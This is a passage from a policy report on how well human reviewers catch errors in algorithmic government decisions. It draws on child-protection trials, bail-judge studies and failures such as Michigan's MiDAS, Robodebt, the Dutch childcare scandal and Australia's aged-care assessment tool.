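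Two of the three authors helped develop the tool. The improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted, but the overall gap widened again in later years. The method also assumes that nothing else at the time affected the treatment of Black and white families differently. Still, the result fits a plausible account in which staff need the power to override the tool, but are more even-handed when they have to justify overriding it.

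### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a 17-month trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, starting in November 2020 and covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For each household, a random draw determined whether the team could see the tool's score. Teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

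Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), which just misses the conventional 5% threshold. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them.

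Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. The teams didn't investigate more families overall, and they didn't simply choose more families with high scores. They seem to have used the score as a quick summary of the family's history, which left them more attention for the new report. In their notes, they referred more often to custody, siblings and recent changes. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

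Both groups of families had a human team, and only access to the tool varied. The trial is therefore good evidence that a score can help trained staff, but it doesn't directly test whether staff improve on the score. The tool could not legally decide alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. On assumptions that favoured the tool, teams with the score still did slightly better than the rule, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The simulated rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

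### What the two agencies had in common

In both places, staff had important information that the tool lacked. They considered the new allegation before looking at the score. The Colorado tool couldn't use the text of that allegation at all, and the agency deliberately limited the tool's information, partly to remind workers that their own expertise mattered.

The staff were also trained for the work. Many in Allegheny had made these decisions before the tool was introduced. In Colorado, workers practised on examples where the score should not determine the decision, such as a child with no recorded history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse.

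Staff also had some time. About a quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, which for a team of five is over an hour of staff time on one report. They also had the authority to disagree with the tool. Allegheny supervisors overrode the "mandatory" label for 21% of the children who had it, according to Cheng and colleagues' original data, and workers in Colorado faced no professional penalty for ignoring the tool. Staff in both counties could discuss hard cases with colleagues.

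No study varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know which matter most. Both agencies opened their records to researchers, and agencies that do so may be better run than most. A housing-benefit reviewer could easily have none of these agencies' advantages. If her screen shows two monthly totals that don't match, and she has two minutes and nobody to ask, she has no more information about the cleaner than the system has.

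## How well do reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

A reviewer can correct a system's mistake, but she can also override a correct output and create a new one. Whether review reduces the total number of errors depends on three quantities: the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct (*d*), and the share of right outputs that they spoil (*f*). Review helps only if

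*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the errors that reviewers remove, as a share of all outputs, and the right side is the errors they add.

Suppose the housing-benefit agency asks reviewers to check the system's verdict on all 10,000 claims, and 5% of the verdicts are wrong. Reviewers who catch 40% of the 500 wrong verdicts correct 200. If they also override 3% of the 9,500 right ones, they add 285 errors. The total rises from 500 errors to 585, even though the reviewers are about 13 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one.

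The same reviewers would do more good with a worse system:

| Wrong verdicts | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

Rearranging the formula gives the break-even error rate, *f* / (*d* + *f*), which for these reviewers is about 7%. As errors become rarer, reviewers have fewer to catch and more correct verdicts they might wrongly override. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers must be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one to reduce errors overall. A reviewer who overrides at random, so that *d* equals *f*, helps only if more than half of the verdicts are wrong.

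The value of review depends on which outputs the agency sends to reviewers. Suppose the system flags 1,000 claims a year and 600 of those flags are wrong because of four-weekly pay, so *e* among the flags is 60%. The same reviewers would clear 240 of the wrongful flags and mistakenly clear only 12 of the correct ones. Checking flags can therefore be worthwhile even when checking every claim isn't, though 360 households would still wrongly lose their payments.

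The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If stopping a family's rent money does five times as much harm as missing an overpayment, 200 corrected suspensions outweigh 285 missed overpayments. But if the 285 errors are instead households that the system had cleared and suspicious reviewers cut off, review does more harm than the raw count suggests.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers *d*, because a reviewer who accepts recommendations too readily lets more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in older research on aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag and also acted on its incorrect advice. A benefits reviewer who sees only flagged claims cannot catch claims that the system wrongly cleared.

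The safety report finds evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, but the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure made it worse. In one example, reported by Green, London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

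People can also trust a system too little, known as *algorithm aversion*, which raises *f*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Among the public, 9% followed incorrect advice, compared with 3.9% of the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets didn't seem any better than the public at accepting correct advice.

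Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is therefore risky, because they will override more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. In the example with 10,000 claims and a 5% error rate, each 1% increase in the share of both correct and wrong outputs overridden, measured in percentage points, corrects five errors and adds 95. Reviewers need to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, which is much harder than changing how much they trust the system overall.

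### Advice that confirms what people think

Reviewers may also follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, which researchers call *selective adherence*. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both this and automation bias in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. Participants could still have missed bad advice by deferring too much to both sources.

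In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. But it took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination, so we can't tell whether civil servants are generally less prone to selective adherence or were just being careful at the time.

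*‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system and found that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. They did not follow the system blindly, so they might well correct some faulty advice. But an officer whose hunch is wrong is likely to reject advice that would have corrected it.

Selective adherence may not show up in an agency's overall figures. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 claimants from each of two groups, and reviewers clear 60 in the group they find trustworthy and 20 in the other. The average *d* is 40%, as before, but 80 people in the second group lose their payments, compared with 40 in the first.

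### Overseeing an AI that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. As Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 528 people in Italy and Germany first acted as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return, which stood in for repaying a loan.

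The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both characteristics out. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with one of the two versions or with no AI. Those with AI saw an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, and the researchers told them whether their version could lead them to discriminate. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

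The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and against Italians. An agency could therefore wrongly conclude from a low agreement rate that its reviewers were deciding independently of the system's bias.

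Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The second conclusion needs qualifying, because people's stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount with either AI as with none. The AI systems didn't remove the professionals' prejudices, but the experiment doesn't show that the advice strengthened them.

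In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't inclined to challenge its guidelines. This is a problem if a government expects reviewers to protect people from the agency that employs them.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to find out whether people and AI generally do better together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the results in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread in performance.

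| Comparison | Difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as a benefits reviewer does. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text, there was a small gain that could be due to chance.

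Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people working alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance on their own, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

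Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Humanwashing* when they infer from the meta-analysis that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss is relative to the AI alone, and the people judging hotel reviews still did much better with advice than without it. A better system can improve an agency's decisions even if reviewers make them slightly worse than the system's own. But in that case the agency has to justify the review on other grounds, such as giving claimants someone who can answer for the decision.

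The experiments also predate today's models. The strongest AI is now better than people at many more tasks, so experiments run today might find more losses like the one with hotel reviews. However, progress in language models doesn't improve the accuracy of the older statistical models that many agencies use.

The results behind the average also vary greatly between experiments, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of that variation. This makes −0.23 a poor forecast for a benefits agency's own reviewers. The split by relative skill is more useful, because the agency can find out before it hires reviewers whether its caseworkers, with the information and time they will actually have, are better than the system at this task.

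### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released more than half of those it recommended detaining.

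The quality of these overrides is hard to measure for two reasons. First, a strict judge will see less misconduct simply because defendants in jail can't miss court. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Second, nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, and the researchers could use the outcomes under different judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

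On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. But the remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These more skilled judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Their skill seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

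The judges had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions during it. The report did contain facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. Staff with more time or direct contact with the person might do better, as some of the child-protection evidence suggests.

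### When an override isn't a mistake

An override may look like an error because the official is pursuing a goal that the system doesn't measure. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines Virginia, which began giving judges risk scores for nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Judges paid some attention to the scores. Offenders just on the low-risk side of the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just on the other side, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one.

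The tool's scores moved jail time from low-scoring to high-scoring offenders without changing the total, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so the tool gave young defendants high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Introducing the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges always followed its scores. In the version published in 2024, they again found no detectable improvement in public safety and interpreted the judges' deviations as a sign of different objectives.

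If leniency toward young people is a legitimate aim, these overrides shouldn't be included in *f*. An agency can use the formula only after it has decided what counts as a correct decision. That is fairly easy when checking whether a household's income was 1,083 euros, but much harder when deciding whether to excuse a claimant who reported a change late because she was in hospital.

Different goals don't justify every override, though. In the Virginia courts where the tool had the most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Different goals also don't readily explain the results for bail judges, because the law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at defendants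 of different ages, races and charges.

### How recommendations shift the decision

Algorithmic recommendations can change judges' decisions a great deal. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who followed a recommendation to be lenient has some protection from blame if the released defendant commits a crime.

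This protection can matter more than the quality of the advice. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined an American detention tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. Their supervisors offset part of this increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people. Adding a second reviewer doesn't help if she uses her authority to restore the system's recommendation.

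Greater accountability could make reviewers either more careful or more cautious. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and consider more information, and suggests giving staff direct contact with those affected. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour after the election.

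These results may be compatible. The elections punished one visible kind of mistake, releasing someone who then commits a crime, while unnecessary detentions rarely make the news. A benefits agency that disciplines staff for missed fraud but not for wrongful suspensions would create the same imbalance. It would do better to hold reviewers accountable for how carefully they check each case, including those where they agree with the system.

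### Explanations, training and feedback

There is only poor evidence that reviewers judge a score better when they understand why the system produced it, although many policies assume this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Explanations didn't change the Dutch police officers' trust either. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

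An explanation is useful only if the reviewer can check it against something. "Reported income differs from payroll by 1,000 euros" accurately explains why the system flagged the cleaner's claim, and it makes the flag look more convincing. A list of the two payment dates would help the reviewer far more, because it is new evidence about the claim.

Training has also had mixed results. Green reports that automation bias persisted in some studies even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Experience with the system doesn't reliably help either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, despite several rounds of practice and an explanation of the algorithm.

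This evidence is not a reason to dismiss all training. A general warning about automation bias doesn't help a reviewer identify which of today's 80 cases is wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment asked for more specific help, including guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm are most relevant, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail. For the housing-benefit agency, an hour of training on pay cycles could help more than a day on the psychology of automation. Such training hasn't been shown to work, but it addresses the reason reviewers miss the error.

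Feedback is harder to provide in government than in an experiment. If a reviewer approves a suspension and the household neither appeals nor calls, she may assume she was right. Agencies would have to follow up on some approved cases to tell reviewers which mistakes they had missed.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Another proposal is to make reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the system's answer. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing", which *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes as an intervention meant to reduce overreliance by prompting people to think more about a recommendation. Wilson and colleagues also treat the order in which person and machine contribute as a choice designers should make deliberately.

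The best argument for having reviewers form an opinion before they see the AI's answer is that two independent opinions contain more information than one opinion that someone else has approved. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which cancelled out. This is quite different from asking one doctor to approve an AI's diagnosis, because a doctor who has already seen the AI's answer is more likely to make the same mistakes.

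Suppose the system is wrong on 5% of the 10,000 housing claims, and caseworkers who haven't seen its decision are wrong on 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 50 claims. They will disagree on 1,400, which the agency can send to a second caseworker. But the errors may well be related. A caseworker who reads the same payroll total of 2,000 euros, without the dates, will probably make the same mistake about the cleaner as the system.

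This approach also takes a lot of time. At 20 minutes a claim, caseworkers would need over 3,300 hours to decide all 10,000 independently, which would use up most of the time the agency hoped to save. The agency could ask for independent decisions only on flagged claims, but the caseworker would then know the system had found something suspicious, so her opinion would not be fully independent. Mixing some unflagged claims into her queue would reduce this problem.

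Agencies could also divide the work so that people do only the parts they are better at. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. The average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so little data it could easily be due to chance. For housing benefit, the system might compare the records and the caseworker might call the household about any discrepancies.

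### From experiments to casework

Most of the experiments don't closely resemble work in a benefits office. Participants classify images or choose between short profiles, and the results are easier to interpret because the researchers know the right answer. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the AI no information that the professionals lacked, and the professionals had no further facts to look up. This made the comparison cleaner but removed a reviewer's main advantage, the ability to find out facts for herself. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how well a caseworker with a telephone and the full file can catch mistakes.

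Experiments may overestimate how well benefits staff catch mistakes on an ordinary day. A participant choosing between 12 pairs of applicants hasn't already reviewed dozens of cases, has no manager asking about the backlog, and knows she is in a study. Research on judges avoids these problems, but judges have far more independence than most benefits staff and are probably less afraid to disagree with a computer.

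An agency would therefore do best to measure *d* and *f* among its own reviewers. Counting overrides isn't enough, because the agency must also know which outputs were wrong, including those that reviewers approved. If 5% of outputs were wrong, thoroughly reinvestigating a random sample of 500 claims would find only about 25 errors. If reviewers had corrected ten of those, the true *d* could plausibly be between about 25% and 60%. The agency could get a more precise figure by adding a few hundred old cases with known answers to the normal queue, as long as reviewers couldn't tell which they were.

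## Why has human review failed in government services?

Reviewers can miss mistakes because they are tired or trust the system too much. But in several well-known government failures, the agency had set up the work so that even a careful reviewer could do little. Some of the systems involved apply fixed formulas rather than learning from data, so not everyone would call them AI, but the people checking them face the same difficulties.

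### Michigan: staff applied a faulty rule

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS identify benefit fraud and impose penalties, often without staff involvement. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency then reviewed its old cases.

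The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count for 62,784 cases in which someone received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those findings. Investigators had also handled the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those, or nearly 10,000.

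By May 2017, the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the original finding came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, which helps to explain why so many errors got past the staff.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. She claims unemployment benefit for the other eight weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer tells the state only that it paid her $6,500 that quarter, which averages $500 a week.

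| | Weeks 1–5 | Weeks 6–13 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each week | $1,300 | $0 |
| What she reported on her benefit claims | No claim | $0 |
| What averaging suggests she earned | $500 | $500 |

She now appears to have hidden $4,000. An investigator who checks the arithmetic will find it correct, and one who follows the agency's rule will reach the computer's conclusion. In the housing-benefit example, averaging would have cleared the cleaner, because that benefit depended on her average income. Michigan's benefit depended on what people earned each week, so averaging was the wrong rule. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging.

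The investigator would have needed weekly pay figures to catch the error, but the agency says employers often failed to supply them. During the review, it reversed these cases by default unless the employer sent a weekly breakdown. A reversal therefore shows only that the evidence didn't support a fraud finding, and the claimant may still have reported something incorrectly. Some of the other mistakes would have been easier to catch. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

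The agency also said that in most of the reversals in its "latest review", people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, many of them still owed a repayment, so it would be wrong to say that 85% of the people accused had been paid correctly. But an overpayment is fraud only if the person meant to deceive, and wage records provide very little evidence of intent.

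This statement is hard to reconcile with the interim count, because averaging can make an overpayment appear where there was none. The agency may have withdrawn the fraud finding in many averaging cases but kept the overpayment finding. It gave no breakdown of the final reversals that would show whether it did this, and it isn't clear whether "latest review" covers the computer-only cases.

Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93% instead of 85%. The 93% figure, which Michigan Public's *State review* reported in December 2016, came from an earlier, incomplete count. The Associated Press (2017) specified that it covered cases the computer had decided. The agency reviewed more than 20,000 such cases in 2016. If the 93% figure is based on those cases, the agency must have reversed roughly 77% of the remaining 20,000 to reach 85% overall.

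Investigators may have caught more errors than the 85% and 44% error rates suggest, because the 44% covers only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose investigators had received 100 cases with the same mix as the computer's, 85 wrong and 15 right. If they kept all 15 correct findings, they would have had to reject 73 of the 85 wrong ones for the error rate to fall to 44%.

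But the two groups may have differed from the start. The agency could have sent investigators the cases with stronger evidence, in which case a lower error rate would be weak evidence of their skill. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that thousands of unsupported accusations stood even though an investigator was involved.

### Robodebt: the same arithmetic without the staff

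Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2016, the welfare agency took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. A student who earned A$26,000 in the second half of the year, after coming off benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight in the first half.

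Before Robodebt, staff looked into such mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme removed most of those checks. It sent letters to people and left them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later refunded hundreds of thousands of people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

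Staff would have given people more protection under Robodebt only if they had kept collecting payslips. An official who divided the annual total by 26 would have repeated the computer's error, as Michigan's investigators seem to have done with quarterly totals.

### The Netherlands: a score without a reason

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model, trained on past applications, to score new ones for the risk that they were incorrect. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these staff received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

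If the housing-benefit reviewer sees only the words "high risk" on the cleaner's file, she won't know to check the payment dates. She can only search the file for something wrong, and long applications often have a missing signature or a slightly incorrect figure. If half of all honest applications have a small fault, she will find one in half of the wrongly flagged files, even if the system picked them at random, and each fault will make the score look right.

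The Dutch tax authority could stop a family's childcare allowance during an investigation, and for years it reclaimed the entire allowance over a minor error or a small unpaid contribution. Some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

The staff in Allegheny County also saw a score without an explanation but still caught some of its errors. However, they had a new allegation to assess and had made their own recommendation before looking at the score. The Dutch reviewers started from the suspicion itself. They probably most needed a specific discrepancy to check, such as a difference between the hours a parent claimed and the hours the nursery billed.

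One of the factors behind each score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this factor was discriminatory. Staff might have objected to it years earlier if they had seen a list of the factors.

Better information for reviewers wouldn't have prevented the whole scandal. Many families came under suspicion without any score from the model, because the authority was investigating their childcare agency. Even a reviewer who understood the score perfectly would have been working under the policy of reclaiming everything.

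### Poland and Spain: staff rarely disagreed

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the system considered furthest from finding work, had access to the fewest programmes. Staff could change the profile, but Jędrzej Niklas, who had studied the system for the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reported in 2019 that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

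Staff changed the profiles of 58 out of 10,000 people. This low override rate doesn't prove that their review was careless, but it does limit how many errors they can have caught. Even if every change was right, they corrected no more than 5.8% of the errors if 1,000 profiles were wrong, or 29% if 200 were wrong. They could have caught most of the errors only if the questionnaire was wrong for fewer than about 1.2% of people, which is hard to believe of a short form used to assess someone's chances of finding work.

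Niklas attributed the low rate of changes to caseworkers' lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and belief that the process was objective. Only the last resembles automation bias. A caseworker who doubts a profile still has good reason to leave it alone if people are waiting to see her and her manager will question the change. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out in statute which personal data the system would use.

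Override rates also miss anything staff do before the system produces an answer. A caseworker who knows how the questionnaire works could enter a more hopeful reply to get the profile she wants, and nobody would record an override.

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who have reported violence by a partner or former partner. Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that officers kept the system's rating in about 95% of cases. The one-way rule is sensible, because the worst mistake is to leave a woman without protection, but it helps only if officers raise ratings that are too low. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk.

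Those 55 deaths show that officers need to check the low ratings as well as the high ones. They don't measure how accurate the ratings are, because the system puts most women in the lower categories, where some killings would be likely even if it worked well.

### Australia's aged care: staff can't change the result

The Polish job centres at least allowed their staff to disagree, but Australia recently took that power away from the people who assess whether older citizens need help at home. An assessor gathers information about someone's health and circumstances and enters it into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which then assigns one of eight funding levels. HelloCare (2025) reports that the health department insists this process is rule-based and not AI.

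In May 2025, according to HelloCare, official guidance still allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results. Assessors lost this power for ongoing home support when the new Support at Home programme started on 1 November. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove the power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which means the guidance still offered it after that decision.

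The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include the instructions managers received just before the launch. Under these instructions, if the tool recommends level 5, the assessor must accept it, because the legal rules fix the criteria for each level and allow no other result. The software still had an override button for certain short-term services and residential care. The department planned to monitor the button's use and raise any overrides outside the guidance with the organisations that employ the assessors, as part of managing their contracts.

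The same documents contain a review by the consultants Taylor Fry of 22,002 trial assessments from 2023. The consultants considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside funding assessments. They said an important consideration in their opinion was that a person might still make the final funding decision, and they did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to work without that person. When the department later prepared an answer for staff worried about losing their clinical judgement, it cited the data from over 22,000 assessments.

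The department makes a reasonable case for the policy. It argues that a fixed formula gives people with similar needs similar funding, and that assessors still use their judgement when they answer the tool's questions. If assessors could also change the result, an older person's budget might depend on which assessor visited. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler, doorstop* (2026) that the assessment system had become more accurate and that waiting times had fallen.

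An assessor's judgement about what to enter can't fix a formula that gives an answer the wrong weight. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) gives dementia as an example. A man with dementia may be physically able to shower but need supervision to do so safely. The Inspector-General says the tool assesses physical ability first, so it may classify him as independent and steer him towards a lower funding level before it takes his dementia into account. An assessor could describe his needs accurately and still be unable to give him more help.

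No one has established how often this happens. The Inspector-General relied on media coverage and on accounts from people in the sector. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, reported in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. But the Ombudsman didn't test whether the results were clinically correct, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman also noted that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool.

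The ban on overrides stops assessors from correcting the tool's mistakes, but also from replacing its right answers with wrong ones. The department hasn't published the figures needed to tell whether restoring their power to override would reduce errors overall. It could find out by allowing overrides in a sample of cases and asking independent clinicians to judge the results.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The Senate had already passed a bill in July to return decisions about support levels to human assessors. The government prefers a narrower route for exceptional cases, expected from January 2027. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for immediate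 changes to the law.

The department has let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, but The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts regard this as a workaround. Editing is the right remedy when somebody entered a wrong answer, but when the answers are right and the result is wrong, an assessor can help only by recording something untrue, such as that a man can't physically shower. That would mislead the next person to read his file and anyone using the records to improve the formula. Letting assessors override the result with a written reason would leave the facts intact.

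Software can also prevent staff from using a power the law gives them. In 2022, Australia changed its rules for job seekers to give officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the largely automated system, which went on stopping payments incorrectly for over two years. Officials couldn't use their new discretion because the process didn't pause for them to make a decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigated why the employment department had failed to implement a change it had developed itself.

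### Detroit: the blame went to the investigators

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition system had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to an image from the shop's security video. As Green recounts, representatives of all three companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

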